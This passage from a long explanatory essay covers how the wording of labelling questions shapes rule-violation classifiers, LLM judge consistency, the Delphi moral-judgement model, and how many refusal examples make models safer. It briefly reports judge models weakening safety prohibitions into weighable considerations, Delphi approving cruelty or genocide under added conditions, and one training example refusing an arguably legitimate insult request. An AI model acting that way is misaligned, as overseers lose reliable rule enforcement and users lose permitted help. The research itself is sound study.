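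Each code had 2,000 photographs or snippets of text, and 20 people labelled every item in each condition. In the factual condition, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If an annotator ticked at least one feature, a program recorded their label as a violation. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

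The 3,373 participants lived in the United States or Canada and came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Nobody could work in two conditions for the same code.

### The size of the gap

For each item, Balagopalan and colleagues compared the share of annotators in the two conditions whose answers amounted to a violation. The shares differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by up to 20 for meals and dogs. Most of the difference came from the factual condition producing more violations. It did so under all four codes, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs.

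Part of this could be simple arithmetic. If all three features are doubtful and an annotator ticks each with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, the program records a violation 49% of the time, although an annotator who considers the item as a whole may see little wrong with it. But this can't be the full explanation, because annotators who hadn't seen the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than those who had.

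The researchers also tested each item separately, and the share with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. With only 20 answers on each side, an item near an even split shows a significant difference only if the gap is about 30 percentage points or more, so the test misses many smaller shifts. Up to one item in twenty can also appear significant by chance. The 3.5% for comments is therefore weak evidence that any particular comment was affected, and the average shift is better evidence for that code.

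The gap was mostly larger for contested items, which Balagopalan and colleagues define as those with at least 20% disagreement among the factual labels. Among contested meals, 63% had significantly different labels. Comments were an exception, as labels differed for 4.9% of uncontested comments but 3.5% of all comments.

These percentages would not carry over to a real school canteen. The researchers chose items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so their collection had a larger share of doubtful cases than would normally come up. In a canteen where most meals are plainly acceptable, the two questions would usually get the same answer. The answers would differ mainly on the few doubtful meals, which people are also likely to argue about.

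### What the wrong question costs a trained model

To see whether the gap carries over to trained systems, Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each set of labels and tested them all on held-out items with normative labels. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the three photographic codes and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate under all four codes and more often predicted a violation where the normative labels recorded none. Testing on held-out factual labels would not reveal this, because those labels also record more violations than the normative ones.

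On average, switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise to the training data, or removing 50 to 95% of the data. Removing 95% would leave about 1,400 of the 28,000 labels available for training and tuning.

The comparison with noise probably understates the problem for larger example sets, because more examples offset random noise but not a harsher standard. The error therefore behaves like mismatch error, even though both groups of annotators came from the same marketplace. The groups answered different questions, and recruiting a more representative group to answer the factual question would not remove the error.

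A larger model helped less than better labels. On the comments, replacing ALBERT with the larger model BERT, while keeping the factual labels, raised accuracy by 2.1%. Keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels raised it by 5.5%. For contested comments the gains were 1.0% and 6.4%, but the second wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Results on the comments varied widely between training runs, and sometimes ALBERT did better than BERT. Both models are very small by current standards, so the exact ratio is weak evidence about today's systems. But a more capable model trained on the factual labels would still learn to predict which boxes people tick when they don't know the rule.

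The extra harshness may affect some groups more than others. In a preliminary analysis, the gap in predicted violation rates between models trained on the two kinds of label was 13.5 points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for comments that mentioned women.

### Why people are more lenient when they judge

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when they judge, because a mistaken finding of guilt may harm someone, while a factual mistake only describes the world wrongly. An annotator who thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad should tick "short skirt" whenever it is more likely than not. One who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation should tick it only when they are at least 75% sure. If both think a skirt is 60% likely to count as short, the first will tick the box and the second will not.

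The experiment did not test this explanation, as Aparna Balagopalan acknowledged in *Study*, an MIT News article about the research. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on the team, says the same in *Community Perspective*, an AI2050 interview. She suspects that people who know they are judging also consider, perhaps unconsciously, the fairness and stability of their society.

Fear of harming someone only loosely explains the pattern across the four codes. The gap was widest for meals and dogs, but if that fear were the main cause, the gap should be widest where there is an obvious person to accuse, such as the wearer of an outfit or the writer of a comment. Perhaps "large" and "a full serving" leave more room for doubt than "obscene", giving annotators more chances to be lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues propose controlled experiments on how subjective the features are, which could help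 to settle this.

The researchers did rule out several other explanations, or at least made them less likely. One was that annotators in the normative condition knew what the judgement was for, and "high skin exposure" may mean one thing at work and another on a night out. The researchers added a third condition, in which annotators were given this context before answering the factual questions. For example, they were told that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap between factual and normative labels remained under all four codes. The added context did not significantly change the factual labels for meals and dogs. For comments, it increased the share of items with different factual and normative labels from about 4% to 10%.

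The subjectivity of the features does not explain the gap on its own either. It would make annotators disagree with one another in both conditions, but it gives no reason for one condition to produce more violations. On subsamples of the data, neither the wording of the question (compliance or violation) nor the order in which annotators gave their verdict and marked the features made a significant difference. The gap also persisted when the researchers controlled for age and gender, which they knew for only some of the participants.

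The researchers released the work in batches, one condition after another, and whoever took up a batch joined that condition, which is weaker than random assignment. For meals, 241 people supplied the factual labels and 262 the normative ones. Each person gave roughly 160 labels, so one unusually strict person could influence many items. All the participants came from one crowdwork platform, and people who apply rules for a living, such as inspectors, teachers and lawyers, may be less reluctant than crowdworkers to find a violation. MIT News reports that the team hoped to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers.

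It is harder to say which set of labels is correct. Balagopalan and colleagues favour the normative labels, because such a system is meant to reproduce the judgements people make about violations. That is convincing for a dress code, where most people would resent a machine stricter than any teacher, but less so for a ban on nuts in a school kitchen, where the school may want a violation recorded whenever nuts might be present. The researchers leave open whether people should establish the facts before they judge, and note that juries usually don't have to report factual findings before giving a verdict. Whoever has authority over the rule needs to decide how to treat doubtful cases and tell the annotators.

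Few companies disclose how they word their labelling questions. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that training on factual labels is standard practice, but they found only a few examples, including systems that check clothing on construction sites and supervise online exams. They recommend that developers publish the questions they asked and, as the simplest precaution, test any system that judges violations on normative labels from the setting where it will be used. Another possible remedy, which MIT News describes as future work, is to train on the existing factual labels and then adjust the model with a small number of normative ones.

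### Annotators' own views or a written policy

The wording of a question also determines whether annotators give their own views or apply someone else's. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) urge developers of language-processing (NLP) systems to choose deliberately between the two. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own beliefs, and the example set works like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief that the developer has set out in written guidelines. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues argue that many example sets fall between the two, because their creators neither encouraged personal views nor wrote guidelines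 good enough to exclude them.

They demonstrated the difference by having 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
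| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given only a short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their personal opinions, and about similar posts. They had apparently fallen back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues chose unusually difficult posts, on which earlier annotators had split two to one. All 60 annotators lived in the UK.

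The guidelines made annotators consistent, with a kappa of 0.78, but kappa doesn't measure whether the people whose posts are judged would accept the result. Written guidelines at least let outsiders read the norm and object to it. In descriptive annotation, the norm depends on who took part, so the developer has to recruit a representative sample. Disagreement is also harder to interpret there, because it may come from a real difference of belief or from carelessness. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) extends the prescriptive method by having annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, which could help a developer find the guideline behind a disputed label.

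Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's methods as factual labelling, since even prescriptive annotators are asked whether a post meets certain criteria, not whether it breaks a rule. They are right about the wording, but Röttger's prescriptive annotators had detailed criteria, whereas annotators in Balagopalan's factual condition had only brief descriptions such as "large". Neither team tested whether detailed guidelines would narrow the gap between factual and normative labels. If the gap comes from how people resolve doubt, detailed guidelines should narrow it, because a dress code that gives a minimum skirt length in centimetres, for example, leaves little doubt to resolve.

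### When language models do the labelling

Later research has mostly extended these findings to other features of the labelling task, and to language models that label or judge in place of people. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), human annotators labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five versions of the task. The version affected how many tweets they labelled as hateful or offensive, and how well models trained on those labels performed.

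Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models under 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech together or separately, received one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence. A model's labels agreed closely when it repeated the same version (median kappa 0.91), but less when the version changed (0.76). The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and the version.

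A larger sample would not reveal this. For offensive language, the usual margin of error for 3,000 tweets is 1.5 percentage points. Including the variation between versions and models widens it to 12.8 points, and labelling more tweets under one version reduces only the part due to sampling. Tests on people do not reliably predict how a model will respond. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6 points but raised the share that models called offensive by 2.7 points. Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on these labels, so the effect on a trained system is unknown.

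The closest parallel with the dress-code experiment concerns judge models, the language models developers use to decide whether an output breaks a rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess 500 conversations against 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, once with each rule on its own and once with all the rules together. Seeing the full set significantly changed verdicts for 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly always made them more lenient. In one conversation, a parent asked about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old, and the assistant suggested trying it for a few weeks. A judge found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57.

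The shift affected some of the rules OpenAI ranks highest, including one on staying within an agreed scope of autonomy. Leniency does little harm when a rule is about warmth of tone, but it can lead the judge to treat a safety prohibition as one consideration to weigh against others.

Liao and colleagues count a judge as inconsistent when its verdict on all the rules together differs from the one implied by its verdicts on each rule separately, where a single broken rule is enough for a violation. The rate of inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some increase is to be expected, because a judge that wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time on each of 57 rules, independently, will raise at least one false alarm in 44% of harmless conversations. This doesn't explain why verdicts on the same rule changed, but it is a reason not to assume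 that the separate verdicts are correct. The study had no human verdicts to show which were. Unlike the dress-code experiment, it used a question about violations in both conditions.

Making the judge go through every rule before giving its final verdict reduced inconsistency in some models and increased it in others. Training one judge to match its own separate verdicts worked better, cutting its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and the two best rewrites both added explicit statements of which rules take priority.

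Splitting a policy into smaller questions is nevertheless a popular remedy for unreliable judges. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched human labels on 80.5% of 200 chatbot responses when it was given a specific statement of how to handle the case, and on 56.5% when it was given only the full policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that no automated evaluator of policy compliance did better than a program that always answers "compliant", and proposes turning each clause into a condition that a program can check. That proposal resembles the procedure that made the dress code harsher, which also checked features one at a time and applied a rule mechanically. Such checks may make verdicts more consistent, but developers still need to compare the results with people's verdicts on whether the policy was broken.

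That comparison has to be made for each model, because models don't all err in the same direction. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judge models assessed whether responses followed a country's documented norms. One disagreed with human annotators on only 15 of 105 labels and was stricter than them in 13 of those cases, while the other disagreed on 14 and was stricter in 12. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), all the open-source models rated situations as more wrong than people did, most of the closed ones came close to human ratings, and Claude rated the situations as less wrong.

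## Delphi: 1.7 million moral judgements from a narrow group

Röttger and colleagues asked developers to choose between recording annotators' own views and having them apply a written policy. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions built Delphi, a language model meant to learn everyday morality from annotators' own views. A user types in an action, a statement or a question, and Delphi returns a verdict. Its verdict is "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child.

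In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements, a collection they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. They wanted Delphi to predict what people would say, and they released the collection without endorsing its judgements.

### How four data sets became 1.7 million examples

Norm Bank combines four existing data sets. Social Chemistry contains crowdsourced rules of thumb about everyday situations, and Moral Stories contains short stories with a moral and an immoral action. Social Bias Frames contains social media posts that annotators marked as offensive or harmless, and ETHICS contains scenarios that people judged clearly wrong or not. Norm Bank takes only short scenarios from the commonsense part of ETHICS. That part has 13,910 training and 3,885 test items, according to *Decomposed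 Trust* (2025).

| Source | Examples in Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | 21,000 |

The writers of Moral Stories worked from Social Chemistry, so about 97% of Norm Bank goes back to a single data set.

Jiang and colleagues used templates to convert all the examples into questions and answers. For example, a partly automatic procedure turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into its opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". Delphi learned to answer "yes, it is kind" to the original and "no, it is kind" to the opposite. Originals and opposites together came to 478,000 statements, or about 239,000 rules if each rule supplied one statement to accept and one to reject.

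In the other 1.2 million examples, Delphi must give a verdict on an action, classing it as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual). An action could appear alone, with a description of the situation, or with both the situation and the person's intention. Each version could be a statement or a question, so one judgement could produce up to six examples. The researchers also varied punctuation, capital letters and grammar so that Delphi would cope with untidy typing. Annotators for ETHICS and Social Bias Frames had given only yes/no labels, so the researchers took the wording of those verdicts from a list they had written.

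These conversions trained Delphi on many phrasings but added no new opinions. They also changed what the labels meant. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) presents the rules of thumb as judgements "from varying perspectives", and notes that even one person may hold rules that conflict. In Norm Bank, the label on a crowdworker's rule records whether "general society" agrees with it, although nobody surveyed the public to find out.

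### What a thousand times more examples achieved

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5. Three of them and another colleague had already trained UNICORN on questions about common sense. The team chose it because moral judgement often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether someone may ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing that live wires are dangerous. Training Delphi on Norm Bank took about 72 hours and four passes through the data.

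Delphi agreed with 86.9% of the held-out labels when trained on 0.1% of the training examples (at most 1,700), and with 93.2% when trained on all of them. The thousandfold increase in examples roughly halved the error, from 13.1% to 6.8%, whereas the noise-free formula for the notice board allows an error a thousand times smaller. If each tenfold increase removed the same share of the remaining errors, that share was about a fifth, and 17 million examples would still leave an error of about 5.5%.

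Delphi did well with few examples partly because T5 had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people praise and condemn one another, so a small sample could mostly teach it how to give its answer. The templates may explain some of the later flattening, because the full set contains many variants of the same judgement, while a random sample of 1,700 examples contains few. A thousand times more examples therefore means fewer than a thousand times more distinct judgements. Wrong or disputed labels also limit the score. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributes.

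The later examples still removed almost half of the errors, and Jiang and colleagues report steady improvement up to the full set. But a developer who already has a few thousand varied examples should expect little improvement from a few thousand more of the same kind, and may gain more by looking for cases the set lacks.

Jiang and colleagues tested this. They trained one version of Delphi on bare actions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixed set was a seventh of the size, but the version trained on it was 89.7% accurate, compared with 87.1% for the other. Training on the larger set gave hardly better accuracy than training on the 0.1% sample of the whole of Norm Bank, which contains both kinds of example.

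The test set also contains cases with context, so the mixed version had the advantage of being trained on the kind of case it was tested on. That advantage would carry over to real use, since people rarely ask about an action like "speaking" without context. However, the researchers used grammatical complexity as a proxy for context, and a long sentence need not contain a morally important detail.

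They also wrote 259 new situations in which added details change the verdict. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the same amount. But other details led it to wrong verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes failures from an early description of Delphi. Delphi called torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but said doing so was okay "if others don't see it". It also accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". Delphi had apparently learned that a good purpose can excuse an act, but not how much each purpose can excuse.

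*NormBank* (2023), a separate project with a similar name, collected context directly. Annotators received a setting and a behaviour, and specified the circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. This design produces contrasting cases. It covers more situations but not more kinds of people, because the annotators were English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers in the United States.

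### The annotators, and why the test set cannot expose them

Jiang and colleagues describe Norm Bank's annotators as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the US. The researchers had no direct access to the annotators and relied on what the source papers reported. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) notes that the public release of Social Chemistry contains no information about its annotators, so the paper's researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the annotators' gender, age and income.

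The cases also came from a narrow range of sources. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that Social Chemistry and Moral Stories draw heavily on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. A dispute that nobody takes to such a forum is less likely to reach Norm Bank, whoever labels it.

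As with the notice board, a mismatch wouldn't show up in the 93.2% accuracy, because the same group labelled the test cases. If Delphi ignores an Indian custom that the American annotators don't know either, its verdict will be counted as correct. Jiang and colleagues also report 92.8% accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples that people checked by hand. The checkers were Mechanical Turk workers too, and the researchers did not record who they were.

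The way ETHICS was made further hides disagreement. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that the dataset's creators hired English speakers in the US, Canada and the UK and discarded ambiguous items, keeping, for example, those on which four of five annotators agreed. Discarding ambiguous items reduces label noise, but it also removes many of the cases that would have shown where people's norms diverge.

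### Testing Delphi against human rights

One way to avoid the problem is to test the system against a standard the annotators did not set. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed everyone has all of these rights and counted any answer that disagreed as a failure.

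Delphi failed on 1.3% of the sentences. Alizadeh and colleagues, who reused the test, list how many sentences concern each kind of identity, so Delphi's failure rates can be converted into counts.

| Kind of identity | Sentences | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 494 | 6.07% | 30 |
| Continent of origin | 304 | 2.96% | 9 |
| Country | 2,546 | 1.81% | 46 |
| Politics | 190 | 1.05% | 2 |
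| Nationality | 722 | 0.97% | 7 |
| Race or ethnicity | 798 | 0.63% | 5 |
| Disability | 1,026 | 0.39% | 4 |
| Religion | 456 | 0.22% | 1 |
| Appearance | 494 | 0.20% | 1 |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 1,064 | 0% | 0 |

Of the 105 failures, 85 concern people's economic position or the country or continent they come from. Delphi did badly on poor and homeless people, and on people from North Korea, Iran and the Middle East. The average failure rate of 1.3% does not show this concentration.

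Not all of these failures show prejudice, because many of the sentences can be read as claims about the world. Some describe violations, such as "are held in slavery or servitude", which Delphi is supposed to reject for every group. But someone who agrees that homeless people are arbitrarily arrested may be reporting an injustice, not approving of it. When Jiang and colleagues added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", failures fell to 0.2%, or about 16 sentences, some of them still about homeless people and North Koreans. The lower figure is a better measure of what Delphi had learned about people's rights, because "should" removes most of the ambiguity.

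These failures also probably don't come from annotators holding different norms, since few of them would deny that homeless people should have human rights. A shortage of examples about homeless people's rights, combined with hostile descriptions in T5's pretraining text, would produce the same errors. The test shows that Delphi departs from a standard, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Jiang and colleagues give a better example of mismatch error. Delphi labels eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, though many people there find it unclean and offensive. Its judgements do vary by place in some cases. For example, it labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. American annotators can label table manners correctly for the United States and still supply the wrong norm for India. Jiang and colleagues also cite research that found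 lower agreement with people in non-English-speaking countries. The left-hand case is a single example, and measuring how often such errors occur would require people in India, Sri Lanka and elsewhere to label the same cases.

### Two attempts at repair

Delphi+ is a version of Delphi trained on extra examples. The researchers selected 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into Delphi's public website, of which about 59,000 concerned gender, race or another social identity. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced 200,000 new examples, and failures on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, or from 0.2% to 0.1% with the "should" wording.

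Adding about 12% to the example set nearly halved the failures on this test, whereas halving the general error had taken a thousand times more examples. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast supports choosing examples to fill known gaps. The new labels also came from crowdworkers, and more labels from the same sort of annotators don't reduce mismatch error, so most of the repaired failures were probably due to a lack of relevant examples. The method can't be expected to correct the left-hand verdict unless some of the annotators know the custom. The annotators also saw Delphi's answer first, which may have led some to accept verdicts they wouldn't have given themselves.

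Delphi-Hybrid adds ten written moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The program splits a query into parts and generates paraphrases, then collects Delphi's verdicts on all of these, along with verdicts from the rules. It checks the verdicts for contradictions and keeps the set with as much total weight and consistency as possible. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

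For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's verdict on the fragment "achieve a greater good" is positive, but its verdict on "mass genocide" is negative, and the rule against killing also gives a negative verdict. The program's final answer is negative, and a reader can see which verdicts produced it.

On difficult queries from the website, Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi, and on Norm Bank it was 2 points less accurate. The rules improve judgement in extreme cases, but they don't work as constraints, because Delphi's verdict on the whole query has a weight of 3 and each verdict from a rule has a weight of 1. Delphi can therefore still outweigh a rule against killing. The film recommender had the same weakness, since a high enough rating could override the parent. Gert's rules also don't cover questions of custom, such as which hand to eat with.

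### Is an average opinion an ethical view?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project and say that no gain in accuracy would make such a system safe. They compare it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close because the ox had a true weight and people's errors cancelled out. They argue that moral questions have no such answer to check against, so the average view may just be the prejudice of the time. In parts of Europe, a majority holds hostile views of Roma people, and a system trained on that majority's judgements could reproduce them.

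*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* offers a partial defence of crowdsourcing, based on the Condorcet jury theorem. If people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. For example, if five independent annotators each have an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time. On this view, Delphi fails because it is poor at identifying which details matter, and its failures aren't evidence against learning from crowds in easy cases.

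The same theorem also supports Talat and colleagues. If a shared prejudice leaves each annotator with only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a larger group is right even less often. The defence assumes that moral questions have right answers and that most people already know them. This is plausible for questions about helping a friend, but much less so for questions about the treatment of an unpopular minority, where people most need a norm to protect them from the majority.

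Talat and colleagues' other main objection is that Delphi turns a description of opinions into a prescription. A survey might report that most American crowdworkers would call an act rude, whereas Delphi outputs "it's rude", which tells the user how to behave. They add that disagreement is valuable in a description of people's views, but someone who wants a single verdict can only treat it as a contradiction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still reports a similar criticism, that Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement when it only represented its annotators.

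The uses that Jiang and colleagues tested support this. In one, Delphi chose between possible next sentences in a story to make the story kinder. That program acts on predicted opinions, so the opinions work as a norm, whatever the researchers intended. In another, further training turned Delphi into a detector of hate speech. For direct questions, it would help if Delphi reported what share of a named group would object to an act. It could do this if its developers had kept enough labels per case to estimate that share.

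Talat and colleagues go further than their argument supports when they recommend building safety into machines without giving them moral judgement, as engineers do with seat belts. A seat belt works the same way for every passenger, but a program that screens posts has to decide which ones to allow, and every setting follows somebody's norm. Their demand that people be able to see the norm and dispute it is more useful, because developers can meet it. Delphi gives a verdict without naming its source, so a user who disagrees does not know whose judgement to dispute.

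### The defence from Rawls

Jiang and colleagues base their reply on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed finding the principles behind people's moral sense by collecting many people's judgements of many cases. He later added that principles of justice must also correct those judgements, a mutual adjustment known as reflective equilibrium. In Jiang and colleagues' account, Delphi supplies the judgements, and later systems can add the principles. They accept that Delphi is not fit to guide people's decisions.

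This answers part of the criticism, since nobody following Rawls's later method would treat a majority view as final. But Delphi doesn't meet the conditions for even the first half. Jiang and colleagues say that learning from examples can work when the set is large, carefully curated and drawn from "people at large". Educated, white American crowdworkers don't represent that population, and the researchers call for worldwide data. They cite research suggesting that moral intuitions vary little between demographic groups, which would make the narrow sample matter less. But the left-hand example shows that this can't be true of every norm in a collection that mixes morality with manners.

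The two repairs also fall short of reflective equilibrium. In Delphi-Hybrid, the rules can change the verdict on a query but are never revised in response to verdicts. Delphi+ uses principles only to choose which questions to ask the crowd.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that starting from many people's judgements limits the influence of the researchers' own values, although they accept that it can't remove that influence. It is probably more limited than if they had written a moral code. But the researchers still chose the sources, worded many of the verdicts, and chose even treatment of human rights as the test. They also counted "discretionary" acts as positive when reporting accuracy on two classes. Most of these decisions are reasonable, but they are harder for an outsider to notice than a written rule.

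### How later models do on the same data

Delphi's lead over other models reflects when the comparison was made. In the 2025 paper, GPT-3 scored 60.2% on Norm Bank without examples and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues took these scores as a sign that models need explicit moral teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues questioned this by testing four older open-weight models on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, without human labels.

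Their method starts with a few random labels, proposes others, and favours sets in which the model can predict each label from the rest and no two labels contradict each other. The resulting labels agreed with Norm Bank's at least 81% of the time for every model. Training on them worked about as well as training on human labels, and slightly better for three of the four models.

If that holds for stronger models, developers could save much of the cost of labelling. The mismatch would remain, because Alizadeh and colleagues counted a label as correct when it agreed with Norm Bank's annotators. High agreement suggests that the text used to train these models already contains many of those annotators' views. A developer who wanted another group's norms would still have to ask members of that group.

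The four models did worse than Delphi on the human-rights test. Their chat-trained versions failed on 9.85% of sentences on average, and the label-search method reduced this to 4.1%. Failures were again much rarer when the sentences used "should", so part of the gap may come from the models treating sentences without it as factual claims.

On clear-cut cases, newer models score close to the maximum. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) tested several models from 2025 on a small sample of ETHICS, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93%. On *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, GPT-4o scored 94.3% in commonsense morality. This result gives some support to Jiang and colleagues' view that people in different societies agree on many moral questions. GPT-4o averaged only 71.3% over all the categories, but several categories required it to get every item in a related group right.

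Scores are much lower on Scruples, a dataset of real anecdotes and pairs of actions from which annotators picked the less ethical one. Jiang and colleagues used it in an early version of Norm Bank. *ProMoral-Bench* found that Claude and Gemini reached only about 60% on a small sample of Scruples, even with the best prompt tested. The models may have misjudged some cases, but where annotators disagree, a model can also lose points for siding with the minority. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two.

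## How many safety examples a language model needs

Delphi got most of its accuracy from the first 0.1% of its examples, probably because its underlying model had already learned from so much text about morality. Developers of chat assistants also rely on pretraining. The pretraining text includes laws, advice columns and reports of trials, which express the norm against helping burglars many times, but it also includes text that breaks the norm. The labelled examples mainly train the model to follow the norm, rather than imitate the text that breaks it, when a user asks for help.

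The noise-free formula for the notice board gives a rough idea of how much earlier reading could reduce the number of examples needed. The program with no restrictions on its rules needed about 14,300 examples, but 120 would be enough if earlier reading had left it only twenty plausible norms. This is only an analogy, because a neural network doesn't keep a list of candidate norms, and it works only if the right norm is one of the twenty. A company's private rule about refunds has probably never appeared in public text, so a model would have to learn it from the examples alone.

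In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training only teaches it the format in which to use them. They trained a version of Meta's language model LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 (April 2023 version) in 43% of comparisons. They also generally preferred its answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 less carefully selected examples.

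Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed how to turn down a harmful request, yet the model answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. It answered only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implied rather than stated. The test doesn't separate the effect of the 13 examples from that of the other 987.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a prompt containing five worked examples, only two of which dealt with harmful requests. Without further training, the model complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. The rest of the prompt may account for some of this, but two examples are far too few to teach a model a norm that is entirely new to it.

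### From 100 to 2,000 refusals

In 2023, several freely available language models could follow instructions but had received little or no safety training. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read 50 answers that one such model gave to malicious instructions and found 44 of them unsafe. They then measured how many safety examples it took to make the answers safer.

The researchers started with 20,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public collection, and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe answer, usually a refusal. The requests came from workers paid to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo reworded the requests as instructions and wrote the safe answers, which the researchers reviewed. They trained two sizes of LLaMA and a model called Falcon, and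 the results were similar.

A separate model scored the answers for harm, from 0 (none) to 4. Scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training set) reduced them substantially. Adding safety examples did not reduce general ability. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the LLaMA trained without them won 30% of the time, and the versions trained with them won 31% to 34%.

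In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe on newer models, with 20,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B gave safe answers to 95% and 93% of harmful prompts, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did so for only 72%. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the model.

One of Bianchi and colleagues' tests supports the view that the model had already encountered the norm before it was trained on safety examples. Without those examples, the model still tended to give a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the claim. Training on the safety examples extended the norm from opinions to instructions. Some of that norm may have come from the Alpaca dataset, which a closed commercial model helped to produce, rather than from pretraining.

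The form of the examples mattered too. Models whose safety examples were questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", followed harmful instructions more often than models whose examples were instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." A person who understood why the question was wrong would hardly need to see the instruction as well. A few hundred examples can be enough, but only if they cover the ways users phrase their requests.

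With so few examples, each decision about what the model should refuse also has more influence on its behaviour. One training example pairs a request for a list of the worst insults with a refusal, though a novelist or a language teacher might reasonably make that request. Bianchi and colleagues accept that some users would not share their assumptions about what is unsafe.

### The house and the balloon

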